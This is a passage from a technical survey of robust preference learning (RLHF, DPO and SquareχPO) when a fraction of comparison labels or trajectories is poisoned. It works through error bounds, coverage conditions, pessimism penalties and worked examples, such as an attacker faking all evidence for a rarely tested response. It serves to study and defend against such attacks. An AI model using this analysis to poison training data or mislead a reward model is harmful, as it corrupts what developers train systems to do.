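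Coverage supplies the opposing force by making the log-likelihood strongly concave, which means that it curves downward in every direction. In the proof, this curvature is at least

(ξ/4 − ε) · L · e^(−2L).

The ε is subtracted because the attacker and the trimming can remove some of the honest coverage, and the condition ξ ≥ 5ε keeps the result positive. The fit settles where the two forces nearly balance, so

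error in θ ≤ (error in the gradient) / (curvature).

If the gradient error is 0.01, a curvature of 0.02 limits the weight error to 0.5, while a curvature of 0.001 allows an error of up to 10. Without uniform coverage, the curvature can be zero in some direction, and this argument then gives no limit.

The last part of the proof converts the weight error into lost reward. A trajectory's feature vector has length at most √H, so a weight error of r changes the value of any policy by at most √H · r. Choosing the best policy under the wrong weights therefore loses at most 2√H · r in reward. The theorem's factor is 2√(Hd) because the proof uses a looser inequality for one of its two steps, and the extra √d is unnecessary.

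### When the bound says anything

In a one-step problem with ten features, the best possible coverage (ξ = 0.1), L = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the bound at ε = 0.01 is about 65, even without f(ε). The factor exp(√ln(1/ε)) is about 8.5, but including δ raises it to 13.9, and the factor e^(2L) is 7.4. The algorithm allows weight vectors up to √10 long, so rewards lie between −3.2 and 3.2 and no gap can exceed 6.3. The bound falls below 6.3 only when ε is under 0.0006, or six comparisons in 10,000. At that ε, the theorem also requires about 36 million comparisons.

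Part of this comes from the method of proof. The proof limits the effect of deleting honest comparisons by using a general result about distributions with bounded moments, which introduces the factor exp(√ln(1/(2δε))). But no honest gradient is longer than L, so deleting a share 2ε of them changes the average by at most 2εL. This simpler bound avoids the factor and, apart from sampling error, does not depend on δ.

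The factor e^(2L) arises because the sigmoid is nearly flat when one response is much better than the other. Suppose the honest result of 1,000 comparisons is 993 to 7, which gives an estimated reward difference of 4.95. Flipping ten wins changes the result to 983 to 17 and lowers the estimate to 4.06. Between evenly matched responses, ten flips move the estimate by only 0.04. If the attacker instead flips the seven losses, the estimate becomes infinite unless the algorithm limits the weights.

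An earlier version of the theorem left this factor out. Zhou and colleagues traced the omission to a reversed inequality, and Mandal and colleagues' current text includes it. The factor may still be too small, because the proof assumes that no reward difference exceeds L. The algorithm allows weight vectors of length √(Hd), so with L = √H the differences can reach H√d. The table compares the factor in the theorem with e raised to that larger difference, for d = 10.

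| Steps (H) | Factor in the theorem, e^(2√H) | Factor for differences up to H√d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 24 |
| 4 | 55 | about 310,000 |
| 9 | 403 | about 2 trillion |

A developer who knows that rewards never differ by more than 2 could restrict the search to weights that satisfy this limit, which would reduce the factor to about 7 for any H. Without that knowledge, the guarantee is vacuous for all but the shortest tasks.

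The dependence on ξ is also uncertain. The last line of the proof contains a term, 3/ξ, that the theorem omits. With this term included, the weight error is of order ε/ξ² when coverage is weak, so halving the coverage could quadruple the bound instead of doubling it. At ξ = 0.05, the omitted term is 60, compared with 13.9 for the term that the theorem keeps (again with C = 1).

The robust covariance estimate increases the data and computing time required. Mandal and colleagues use the sum-of-squares method of Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, with moments of order about ln(1/ε). The method's sample size and running time are quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like d raised to a power that increases with ln(1/ε). This is far more than the d/ε² in the theorem.

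### A simpler argument for false labels

Zhou and colleagues get a cleaner result for one-step problems in which the attacker changes only labels. They use ordinary maximum likelihood without trimming and limit the length of θ to B. They scale the difference features to length at most 1 and define uniform coverage as a smallest eigenvalue of at least ξ.

The proof takes only a few lines. Flipping one label changes the average gradient by x/n, which has length at most 1/n, so flipping a share ε of the labels changes it by at most ε. The curvature is at least γξ, apart from sampling error, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the sigmoid's slope at a reward difference of B. Dividing one by the other gives

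error in θ ≤ ε/(γξ), and suboptimality gap ≤ 2ε/(γξ).

Sampling error adds a term that shrinks like 1/√n. With B = 1, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 1.0. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 2, which makes the bound informative but weak. At ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1.

This bound is close to the actual damage in the earlier example, where a developer spread 1,000 labels evenly over ten directions. Ten flips in one direction lowered its estimated reward difference from 1.10 to 0.62, a drop of 0.48. The sigmoid's slope at 1.10 is 0.1875, so the bound on the drop is 0.01/(0.1875 × 0.1), or about 0.53. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the factor 1/ξ is the best possible. When ξ has its largest value, 1/d, their bound matches the lower limit of order dε, except for the factor 1/γ.

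Their argument extends to an attacker who also rewrites responses, which they do not consider. The developer would first have to discard every comparison whose difference feature is longer than 1. Each replacement could then change the average gradient by at most 2/n and reduce the second moment in any direction by at most 1/n. The error in θ would be at most 2ε/(γ(ξ − ε)), which is proportional to ε when ε is small compared with ξ. This bound would not require whitening, filtering or trimming. Filtering can still help if the length limit has to be far above the typical spread in any one direction, as it does for features with 100 entries of variance 1.

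### Private labels and DPO

Some developers add noise to labels so that nobody can be sure what a particular person answered. In randomized response, each label stays the same with probability q and flips otherwise. The learner can correct for this on average by replacing each received label z with c(z + q − 1), where c = 1/(2q − 1). If q is 0.73, c is about 2.2, and if q is 0.62, c is about 4.2.

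Zhou and colleagues find that poisoning can do more harm when it happens after the privacy noise is added. If the attacker acts before then, the privacy step adds noise to the false labels as it does to the rest, and the poisoning term stays at ε/(γξ). If the attacker acts afterward, the learner's correction magnifies each changed label by c, and the term becomes cε/(γξ). At q = 0.62, poisoning 1% of the noisy labels can do as much harm as poisoning 4.1% of the original ones. The sampling error grows by the factor c in both cases.

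They also tested this on GPT2-large, a small language model, with 1,697 synthetic preferences about financial decisions. At q = 0.62, they flipped a random 10% of the labels either before or after the privacy step. The trained model beat its starting point in 64.4% of comparisons when labels were flipped before the privacy step and 58.6% when they were flipped after it, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6 points over five runs. This agrees with the theory, although their attacker did not choose which labels to flip.

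The limit on the weight error also applies to DPO with a log-linear policy, because DPO leads to the same regression. The fitted vector is β times the change in the policy's weights since supervised training. Dividing by β to recover the policy enlarges the error, but the range of rewards is proportional to β, so the two effects cancel. Combining the inequalities of Zhou and colleagues gives a gap of order Bε/(γξ), where B bounds the policy's weights and γ now depends on βB. They state the result with ε/ξ only for RLHF, but under uniform coverage the gap for DPO depends on ε and ξ in the same way.

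### Tasks with several steps need coverage twice

The second coverage condition comes from Zhang and colleagues' method, which works backward from the last step. At each step, it uses robust regression on the current features to predict the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. The data must therefore cover the situations and actions themselves as well as the differences.

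Suppose a robot can open a door that leads to an empty room, and only 100 of 10,000 comparisons include a trajectory in which it opens the door. The other comparisons test every room thoroughly, so the learned rewards are accurate. An attacker who controls 1% of the data rewrites those 100 trajectories so that the door appears to lead to the charging station. All the evidence about the door is now false, and a robot that needs to recharge will open it every time. An attacker who can change only labels cannot falsify where the door leads.

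Mandal and colleagues therefore also require Σ_avg ≽ ξL·I. Re-pairing a fixed set of trajectories can increase one kind of coverage only by reducing the other. If the features have mean zero, pairing trajectories independently makes Σ_diff and Σ_avg equal in expectation, which is a reasonable compromise when both matter.

The transition error alone can make the bound uninformative. With ten steps, ten features, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the term H³ε/ξ is 100 if the constant is one. Total rewards in this setting lie between −31.6 and 31.6, so no gap can exceed 63.2.

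### Several agents

Nika and colleagues extend the result to tasks in which several agents act at once, each with its own reward, and every comparison carries one label per agent. They measure failure by the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

Their algorithm fits each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood and treats every weight vector within a certain distance of the estimate as plausible. It then calculates a low estimate of what each agent earns under a joint policy and a high estimate of what that agent could earn by deviating. The high estimate minus the low one, summed over agents, is an upper bound on the Nash gap, apart from a small error. The algorithm returns the joint policy that minimizes this sum.

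With p agents and enough data, the Nash gap is at most of order

Hp · ε · [exp(H + √ln(p/(2δε)))/ξ_R + (H√d + s)/ξ_P],

where s is the size of the noise in the rewards. This formula separates the two kinds of coverage. ξ_R measures coverage of the feature differences between trajectories and controls the error in the rewards, while ξ_P measures coverage of situations and actions at each step and controls the error in the transitions. More varied comparisons can reduce the first error without reducing the second.

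The bound grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the number of agents, p, because apart from one linear factor, p appears only inside a logarithm. But the bound also contains the exponential factor from the single-agent proof. With three agents, five steps, ten features, ξ_R = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the reward term is about 7,500 if the constant is one, whereas the Nash gap in such a task cannot exceed about 95.

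The search is also impractical because the algorithm evaluates every joint policy. Suppose five agents each choose between two actions in ten situations. Each agent has 2¹⁰ deterministic policies, so together they have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations for a single step, and randomized policies add infinitely many more. Nika and colleagues have a quasi-polynomial method, but it searches for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their actions and none can gain by deciding in advance to abandon the arrangement. That method requires less coverage, and its error bound grows with √ε.

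## Guarantees when only the target policy is covered

When coverage is not uniform, an attacker may be able to fabricate all the evidence for a response that rarely appears in the data. A learner can limit the damage by treating the evidence for such responses as unreliable. Zhang and colleagues develop this approach for numerical rewards, where it is easiest to understand.

### Penalties for thin evidence

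Suppose a developer has 10,000 rewards between 0 and 1. Action A supplies 9,980 of them, with an average of 0.60, and action B supplies the other 20, with an average of 0.90. An attacker who controls 1% of the data could have faked all of B's rewards, yet a learner that picks the highest average would choose B. Pessimism means subtracting a penalty that is larger when there is less data. If the penalty is √(ε/share), where ε is the attacker's fraction of the data and "share" is the action's fraction, it is 0.10 for A and 2.24 for B. A then has the higher score, at 0.50.

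Pessimism is also the reason why the data need to cover only the target policy. Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the error in the estimate. An action's score then never exceeds its true value, and never falls short of it by more than twice the penalty. Since the learner picks the policy with the highest score,

true value of the learned policy ≥ its score ≥ target's score ≥ target's true value − 2 × target's average penalty.

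The gap is therefore at most twice the target's average penalty, summed over the steps of the task. Penalties on actions the target never takes do not affect the bound, however large.

When actions share features, Zhang and colleagues make the penalty proportional to √ε times the square root of the action's leverage, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ is the covariance of the features in the data. Their robust regression has a typical prediction error of order √ε, and the error for a single action is at most that multiplied by the square root of its leverage. The average leverage is d in the dataset and at most C_rel · d under the target policy, so the target's average penalty is at most of order √(d · C_rel · ε).

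The full bound, apart from sampling error and logarithms, is

[(σ + H)H + H²√d] · √(d · C_rel · ε),

where σ is the noise in the rewards. The extra √d in the second term comes from protecting Λ itself. An attacker who rewrites a share ε of the features can change any second moment by up to ε, so the method adds ε to every eigenvalue of Λ. The weight vector can be as long as H√d, and this adjustment can then add an error of order H√(dε). For a one-step problem with ten features, C_rel = 2.5 and ε = 0.01, √(d · C_rel · ε) is 0.5, but the second term is 1.6, and no gap can exceed 1. At ε = 0.0001 the second term is 0.16.

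The bound holds for every target policy and is tighter for policies the data cover better. The algorithm does not require the target or its C_rel as input, so the policy it learns competes with every policy the data cover.

### A simulation of two penalties

Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed a different penalty for online learning in 2019, proportional to ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻²φ). With one feature per action, it equals ε/share, while Zhang and colleagues' penalty equals √(ε/share). For ε = 0.01, the table compares both penalties with the largest change an attacker can make to an average of rewards that each lie between 0 and 1.

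| Action's share of the data | Largest possible change | ε/share | √(ε/share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The older penalty is exact until the action's share falls below ε, then becomes far larger than any possible harm. The newer penalty is too large almost everywhere but grows more slowly.

The comparison is less obvious when actions share features, so Zhang and colleagues simulated it in three dimensions. They drew a million samples from a truncated Gaussian, set ε to 0.01 and shrank the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance from 1 toward 0. They then averaged each penalty over 1,000 test points and compared it with the largest error an attacker could cause by changing rewards and transitions. With good coverage, the older penalty was only slightly above that error, but it rose steeply as coverage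 worsened. For a fixed dataset, the older penalty levels off at a value proportional to the number of samples, so collecting more data can increase it. The newer penalty was too large when coverage was good but stayed about the same at every level of coverage.

Neither penalty was tight everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues think that improving on √ε under partial coverage would probably require a new penalty. Their own penalty does let the earlier online algorithm tolerate more corruption. With linear features, the share of T rounds that can be corrupted rises from T^(−3/4) to T^(−1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, that is an increase from 10 corrupted rounds to 100.

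### A set of plausible rewards

In preference learning, the rewards themselves are uncertain. Suppose a developer has 800 comparisons that test accuracy, 200 that test courtesy and none that test formality. The better response wins three times out of four on both accuracy and courtesy, so the estimated weight on each is 1.10. The labels don't constrain the weight on formality, but the algorithm of Mandal and colleagues limits the length of the weight vector to √(Hd), which is 1.73 here, so the weight on formality could be anything from −0.77 to 0.77.

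Under uniform coverage, the curvature of the log-likelihood limits the error in every weight. Here the curvature is zero along formality, so Mandal and colleagues compare likelihoods instead of weights. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights and θ* the true ones. They prove that the average log-likelihood of θ̂ exceeds that of θ* by at most

ζ = 6εH√d,

plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This works because one false comparison can favor θ̂ over θ* only by a limited amount. The algorithm keeps every weight vector whose average log-likelihood is within ζ of the fitted one. With high probability, this confidence set contains θ*.

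The same lemma covers ordinary maximum likelihood, so the guarantee does not depend on trimming. A developer who skips trimming can also skip the whitening that precedes it. Whitening requires the inverse of Σ_diff, which may not exist under partial coverage.

The confidence set is much wider than the attack requires. The table shows the lowest courtesy weight in the set, with accuracy fixed at its estimate and no sampling error. The last column shows the lowest weight an attacker could really be hiding, which we find by undoing ten flips (ε = 0.01) or one flip (ε = 0.001) among the 200 courtesy labels.

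| ε | Lowest courtesy weight in the set | Lowest weight the attacker could be hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.04 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 1.07 |

When ε falls tenfold, the distance from the estimate of 1.10 to the lowest weight in the set shrinks only threefold, from 2.14 to 0.71, while the distance the attacker can actually move the estimate shrinks almost tenfold, from 0.25 to 0.03. The first distance shrinks more slowly because the log-likelihood, near its peak, falls with the square of the distance from the peak, so an allowance of order ε allows errors of order √ε.

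### Planning for the worst reward

The developer next looks for a policy that does well under every reward in the set. Mandal and colleagues calculate each policy's smallest advantage over a reference policy across these rewards, then look for the policy with the largest such value. They subtract the reference policy's reward because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the example, a formal response does badly if the weight on formality is −0.77, and a casual one does badly if it is 0.77, so the best choice is to stay neutral.

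The set contains the true reward, so this policy's true advantage is at least its smallest advantage. The target's smallest advantage may be below its true one, but only by an amount that depends on how well the comparisons cover the differences between the target and the reference. The resulting loss is at most of order

(1/γ) · √C_rel · √(εH) · d^(1/4),

plus sampling error. Here γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible reward difference, which converts errors in winning chances into errors in rewards.

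Checking every policy against every reward would take far too long. Mandal and colleagues instead choose the reward first, in a step their conference slides call pessimistic planning. They search for the reward that minimizes the best policy's advantage over the reference, then plan for that reward. For linear rewards this is a convex problem, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but that is not guaranteed if the reward model is a neural network whose parameters are all trained.

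The last step has a flaw, because the best policy for the worst reward can do badly under other rewards in the set. Suppose a feature is 1 for formal responses and −1 for casual ones, and every response in the data is formal. The weight on this feature could then be anything from −1 to 1. The reference and the target are both always formal. If the weight is zero or more, no policy can beat the reference, so the best policy's advantage is zero. If the weight is −0.001, an always-casual policy has an advantage of 0.002. A search that stops there is within 0.002 of the minimum, but it returns the always-casual policy, which scores 2 less than the target if the true weight is 1.

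The proof by Mandal and colleagues misses this case because it bounds the difference between two minima by the smallest distance between the two functions, when the argument needs the largest. The usual remedy is to return a random one of the policies computed during the search. If the search uses accurate gradients, the average result is close to the best worst-case value, so the √ε rate described below still holds.

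### Searching with values alone

A downhill search needs to know how the best achievable value changes with the reward weights. The robust planning method of Zhang and colleagues returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. Mandal and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient by random perturbation:

1. Run the planning method with the current weights θ and record the estimated value.
2. Pick a random direction u, run the method again with weights θ + tu, and record the new value.
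3. Divide the change in value by t, which gives an estimate of the slope along u.
4. Repeat with many random directions and combine the slopes into a gradient.

The step size t affects two sources of error in opposite directions. If each value can be off by f, the slope can be off by about f/t, so small steps magnify the error. Large steps average the function over distant weights, which adds an error proportional to t. With constants of one, the total error is f/t + t. At f = 0.1, a step of 0.01 gives an error of about 10, and a step of 1 gives 1.1. The best step is √0.1, or about 0.32, which gives an error of 0.63.

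The error at the best step is of order √f. Under partial coverage f is itself of order √ε, so the final rate is ε^(1/4). The bound on the suboptimality gap, without sampling error, is

f + 8√f · (Hd)^(1/4) + (1/γ) · √C_rel · √(εH) · d^(1/4),

up to a constant in the last term, where f is of order H²d√(C_rel · ε). This requires a finite C_rel for the differences between responses and another for the outputs themselves.

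The search also takes a lot of computation. According to Mandal and colleagues, it runs the planning method on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ times, which is about 240 million for one step, three features and ε = 0.01. Their theorem requires at least that many comparisons.

### Searching with gradients

A policy's value is ⟨θ, m⟩, where m is its average feature vector. The gradient of the best value with respect to θ is therefore the best policy's m, so the random perturbations are unnecessary if the planning method returns m.

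Estimating m is easy when the system gives a single response to each prompt, because the developer can run the policy on the prompts and average the features of its responses. In longer tasks, m also depends on how actions change the situation, and the learner must estimate those effects from poisoned data. Mandal and colleagues solve this problem with a robust version of Gabbianelli and colleagues' primal-dual method.

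The method treats planning as a linear program. The variables are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and the constraints keep these frequencies consistent from one step to the next. A primal-dual method gives each constraint a penalty weight. It alternately adjusts the frequencies to increase reward and the weights to discourage violations, until neither adjustment brings further gain. Because there may be infinitely many situations, the method stores only d numbers per step for the frequencies and d for the weights.

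Each adjustment follows an average over data points, and the attacker can distort that average. Mandal and colleagues therefore replace it with a robust mean whose error is of order √ε. At the end, they multiply β, the stored numbers for the frequencies, by a robust estimate of the covariance Λ to obtain m.

The generalized coverage ratio ν appears because the target's average features have to equal Λβ. The β that achieves this is Λ⁻¹m, whose squared length is ν, and the search region has to be large enough to include it. The resulting planning error is of order

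ν · √ε · H² · d^(3/2).

The proof assumes that the length of β is at most ν, but the definition implies that it is at most √ν. When ν is more than 1, the proof could therefore use a smaller search region, and the factor ν in the bound could become √ν. In the earlier example with accurate and courteous responses, this would reduce the factor from 6.6 to 2.6.

The gap for the whole pipeline is at most twice the planning error plus the same reward term as before, and both terms are of order √ε. The method needs about 1/(εν) runs of the planning method, which is about 15 when ε = 0.01 and ν = 6.6.

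### How much of the error is due to coverage

The same example has one step, three features, C_rel = 2.5 and ν = 6.6. Its two covariance matrices are equal, so both results apply to it. Rewards lie between −1.73 and 1.73, so no gap can exceed 3.5. The table gives the parts of each bound with unspecified constants set to one.

| Part of the bound | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | 1.6 | 0.16 |
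| Planning and search with values alone | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Planning and search with gradients | 6.9 | 0.69 |

With 1% of the comparisons poisoned, neither guarantee is informative. With one comparison in 10,000 poisoned, the total is 2.5 for the search with values alone and 0.85 for the search with gradients. For a system that gives single responses, the developer can choose the best response and compute the gradient directly, so only the first row remains, and the bound is informative even with 1% of the comparisons poisoned.

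The rate ε^(1/4) comes from the search, not from coverage. Mandal and colleagues explain in their slides that each call to the planning method has an error of order √ε, and that estimating gradients from the resulting values increases the error to order ε^(1/4). If the planning error were of order ε, as it is when the data cover every direction of the outputs, the same search would have an error of order √ε.

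The √ε in the primal-dual method also comes partly from the technique used. Mandal and colleagues apply a general result for data with bounded variance, but the vectors they average also have bounded length. If a developer discards features outside the permitted range and takes an ordinary average, the attacker can move that average by only order ε. With enough data, the planning error would also be of order ε.

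The uncertainty about the reward would still be of order √ε. The courtesy example suggests that the confidence set is part of the cause, because the set was far too wide even though courtesy was well covered. Coverage acts as a multiplier on the reward term, so doubling C_rel multiplies that term by 1.4, and if C_rel is infinite there is no guarantee. These upper bounds do not show whether a better method could avoid the √ε dependence.

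Learning from numerical rewards requires less coverage than learning from comparisons. Zhang and colleagues prove a √ε guarantee assuming only that C_rel is finite, while Mandal and colleagues' corresponding result for tasks with several steps also requires ν to be bounded.

### Several agents

Covering the target policy is not enough when several agents interact. Suppose that in the data, two companies always keep their prices high. If one company could earn more by cutting its price, high prices are not an equilibrium, but this cannot be learned from data that contain no price cuts. Unilateral coverage therefore also includes every deviation from the target policy by a single agent. Nika and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning in such games, even with clean data. With only one agent, every policy is a deviation, so the condition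 means covering all policies.

Nika and colleagues measure this coverage with two numbers, C_R for differences between trajectories and C_P for situations and actions. The data's second moment in every direction must be at least C_R or C_P times that of any deviation, so 1/C_R acts as a relative condition number. Their algorithm builds a likelihood-based confidence set for each agent's reward and searches it for an unfavorable reward. It then compares all joint policies in the same way as their algorithm for uniform coverage, but adds a penalty like the one for numerical rewards.

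No primal-dual theory exists for these games, so Nika and colleagues replace the gradient with the difference between the average features of μ and μ_ref, the two policies that generated the data. A robust mean estimates this difference with an error of order √ε. The difference is the same at every step of the search and for every agent. If μ and μ_ref are the same policy, it is zero apart from estimation error, so the search has no direction, even though the comparisons may cover every deviation.

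With p agents and enough data, the theorem bounds the Nash gap by order

(1/√C_R + 1/√C_P + 1/√T₁) · H^(5/2) · p · d^(3/4) · √ε,

where T₁ is the number of gradient steps. For three agents, five steps, ten features, C_R = C_P = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, this is about 300 if T₁ is large. The gap in such a task cannot exceed about 95, so the bound becomes informative only when ε is below about 0.001. It also has no factor for the slope of the sigmoid, which appears at the same point in the result of Mandal and colleagues, so the real threshold may be lower still.

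Comparing every joint policy is impractical, so Nika and colleagues give a second algorithm that searches for a coarse correlated equilibrium. It works backward from the last step and treats the choice in each situation as a separate game. In each game, the agents repeatedly adjust their action probabilities using Optimistic Hedge, which favors actions that have done well and gives extra weight to the latest round. Their average joint behavior approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Stopping after T₂ rounds adds only a term of order Hp²/T₂ to the bound, so the rate remains √ε.

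The running time is quasi-polynomial. Besides polynomial terms, it includes the factor (pd)^(ln(1/ε)), which comes from robustly estimating the covariance. With three agents and ten features, this factor is about 6 million when the poisoned fraction ε is 0.01 and 16 billion when it is 0.001. A smaller poisoned fraction improves the guarantee but also increases the running time.

### When nobody knows ε

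All of these methods need ε as an input to set the size of the pessimism penalty, the width of the confidence set and the number of comparisons to trim. However, a developer who has just bought labels from strangers doesn't know the value of ε.

Under partial coverage, every method needs this information. Zhang and colleagues consider any algorithm whose gap shrinks to zero as a clean dataset grows. For every ε up to 1/2, they construct a problem in which an attacker with budget ε can force a gap of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4, even though the target's relative condition number is at most 2.

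Their proof uses a choice between two arms, the usual name for the options in such problems. Suppose a developer has 10,000 rewards, of which 100 come from the first arm and are all 1. The other 9,900 come from the second arm and average 0.5. Two different situations could have produced this dataset:

- The data are clean, and the first arm always pays 1.
- The first arm always pays 0, and an attacker with 1% of the data changed all 100 of its rewards to 1.

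An algorithm that learns from clean data must choose the first arm, because the first explanation may be correct. If the second is correct, this choice loses 0.5, even though the data covered the better arm almost perfectly, with a relative condition number of 1.01.

A learner that knows ε may be as high as 0.01 has reason to be careful, even though it still cannot tell which explanation is right. With the penalty √(ε/share), the first arm scores 0 and the second scores 0.40, so the learner picks the second. If the data are actually clean, this choice loses 0.5. The guarantee allows this loss, because the first arm's relative condition number is 100 and √(C_rel · ε) is 1.

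The problem disappears as coverage improves. When the first arm supplies a share s of the data, the loss in the attacked case is ε/(2s), which is 0.05 when s is a tenth and 0.01 when s is half. Under uniform coverage, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses no penalty and needs ε only if its regression method does. The maximum-likelihood method that Zhou and colleagues analyze for false labels does not use ε.

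The same difficulty arises with comparisons. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons test a blunt response against the usual one, and the blunt one wins 75 times. People may prefer the blunt response, with a reward difference of 1.10. Or the usual response may have won 75 times before an attacker flipped 50 of those labels, only 0.5% of the dataset. In that case, a learner that trusts the labels switches to the blunt response and loses 1.10 in reward, when it could have kept the usual response without any new data.

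A developer who has to guess ε may choose the worse arm by guessing too low or too high. Suppose the first arm supplies 2% of the rewards, with an average of 0.9, and the second supplies the rest, with an average of 0.5. The learner chooses the first arm if the guess is below about 0.44% and the second if it is higher. An attacker with 1% of the data could have raised the first arm's average from 0.4 to 0.9. A guess of 0.1% would then lead the learner to choose the first arm, whose true average is 0.1 lower than the second's. If the data are clean, a guess of 1% leads it to choose the second arm, whose average is 0.4 lower than the first's.

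The guarantee still holds if the guess for the attacker's budget ε is too high, because an attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can. The bound is weaker, however. At the rate √ε, a guess four times too high doubles it. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. A developer mainly concerned about an attack should therefore choose the highest plausible value and accept that the policy will miss some real improvements that have little evidence behind them.

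More data on the doubtful option would reduce the need to guess. Zhang and colleagues note that an online learner can try both arms equally often, which leaves an error of only order ε in the first arm's average. They also cite an online method that reaches a gap of order √(C_rel · ε) without knowing ε, if it starts with an exploration policy that covers the target. An offline developer can get a similar benefit by collecting more comparisons, before training, of any response that looks good based on little data, provided the attacker does not control a larger share of the new labels than of the old ones.

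## Whether weaker coverage must cost more

The guaranteed bounds on loss grow with √ε under partial coverage, but almost in proportion to ε under uniform coverage. The known lower bounds don't explain this difference, because they assume uniform coverage and are linear in ε, like the limit of order dHε for the best possible dataset. Nika and colleagues leave open "whether weaker coverage implies tighter lower bounds", where a tighter lower bound means a larger unavoidable loss. An attacker may be able to do more harm when coverage is partial, or existing algorithms may fail to use all the information in the data. Zhang and colleagues hoped for the second explanation, and suggested that a better pessimism penalty might close the gap.

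There appears to be no published answer for reinforcement learning or RLHF. For single-step tasks, however, an answer follows from known facts about regression, and it depends on how partial coverage is measured. If only the relative condition number C_rel or the average density ratio is bounded, an attacker who can choose which labels to change can force a loss of order √ε, whereas if the largest density ratio is bounded, the loss is of order ε.

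### Linear guarantees under partial coverage

*SquareχPO* (2025) introduced an algorithm of the same name that differs from DPO in two ways. DPO sets a response's implied reward to β ln u, where u is the new policy's probability for that response divided by the reference policy's. SquareχPO uses β(u + ln u), which it takes from an earlier method called χPO. Making a response 100 times as likely then requires an implied reward of about 105β instead of 4.6β, so a few labels can seldom move the policy far from the responses in the data. SquareχPO also replaces the log loss with a squared loss,

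(2P − 1 − z)²,

where P is the fitted chance that the first response wins, and z is 1 if it won and −1 if it lost. One label can add at most 4 to this loss, whereas the log loss has no upper limit.

The original guarantee for SquareχPO had a poisoning term of order √ε. Weng and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm again and reduced the term to κ · ε, with

κ = e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √C_avg.

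Here R_max and C_avg are the reward bound and the average density ratio from earlier, and V_max bounds the differences between implied rewards. With R_max = V_max = 1 and C_avg = 1.56, as in the earlier example with accurate and courteous responses, κ is about 9.2. If the unspecified constants are one, the bound at ε = 0.01 falls from 0.92 to 0.09. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here, so the old bound ruled out almost nothing, but the new one is useful.

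The improvement comes from a single step. Suppose honest labelers prefer the first response 70% of the time, so the average of z is 0.4. Under uniform-rate corruption with ε = 0.01, the average of the observed labels must lie between 0.386 and 0.406. In general, corruption shifts the average by at most 2ε for any pair. With enough data, the squared loss fits these shifted averages, so its mean squared error is of order ε². The earlier analysis allowed a mean squared error of order ε. The typical error is the square root of these, which is of order ε in the new analysis and √ε in the old one.

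Weng and colleagues remark that SquareχPO can be used without knowing ε. Its loss function does not contain ε, but the theorem guarantees the bound only for a suitable β. In the corresponding theorem for their log-loss method, the best β is proportional to the estimation error, which poisoning increases. If a developer's guess of that error is ten times too low or too high, that theorem's bound becomes about 3.4 times larger. The SquareχPO result is consistent with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that every method needs ε under partial coverage. Their proof uses an attacker who fakes all the evidence for one option, which an attacker who corrupts every label with the same small probability cannot do.

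A linear term also appears in Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They study numerical rewards and measure corruption by its total amount ζ over n trajectories, so ζ/n plays the part of ε. Their algorithm gives less weight to data points that are unusual compared with the rest of the dataset, because a false reward has the most influence there. The weights depend on how unusual each point is, which itself depends on the weights, so the algorithm recalculates them until none grows by more than a factor of two. With enough data, the loss is at most of order

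(ζ/n) · CC,

where CC is a weighted coverage coefficient for the optimal policy.

If the data also cover every direction about as evenly as possible, CC is at most of order d, and the loss is of order dζ/n. Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound and describe the √ε result of Zhang and colleagues as suboptimal. But the lower bound assumes that the data cover every direction, so the match is not established for partial coverage. A small example shows how large CC can become when coverage is partial.

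### A direction that few comparisons test

No published paper appears to contain the following calculation for preferences, although Chen and colleagues print its central step for linear regression.

A developer has 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 test humor and the rest test other features. Each of the 100 compares a very humorous response, with a humor score of 1, to a plain one, with a score of 0. The system can also give a slightly humorous response, scoring 0.1, or a slightly solemn one, scoring −0.1. Neither is in the data, but because the reward is linear, the 100 comparisons determine their rewards too.

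The humorous response wins about 75 of the 100 comparisons if people like humor and about 25 if they dislike it, which correspond to reward differences of +1.10 and −1.10. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can change all 100 labels. If the attacker replaces them with coin tosses, the two cases look exactly alike, and on average only half the labels have to change.

In the world where people like humor, the target policy always gives the slightly humorous response, and in the other world it always gives the slightly solemn one. Either way, it earns 0.11 more than a plain response would. A learner whose responses have an average humor score of m loses 1.10 × (0.1 − m) in the first world and 1.10 × (0.1 + m) in the second. These losses always add up to 0.22, so at least one of them is 0.11 or more. The learner gets the smallest worst-case loss, 0.11, by staying plain. Knowing ε, having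 more data of the same kind, or having unlimited computing time would not reduce it.

Both targets are well covered. The data's second moment for humor is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. Each target's second moment for humor, compared with a plain response, is 0.1², which is also 0.01, so C_rel is 1.

More generally, let a share p of the comparisons test humor. A target with relative condition number C_rel can then have a humor score of at most √(C_rel · p). By changing a share ε of all labels, the attacker can shift the winning share in the humor comparisons by ε/p. Multiplying the two gives a loss of order

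ε√(C_rel/p).

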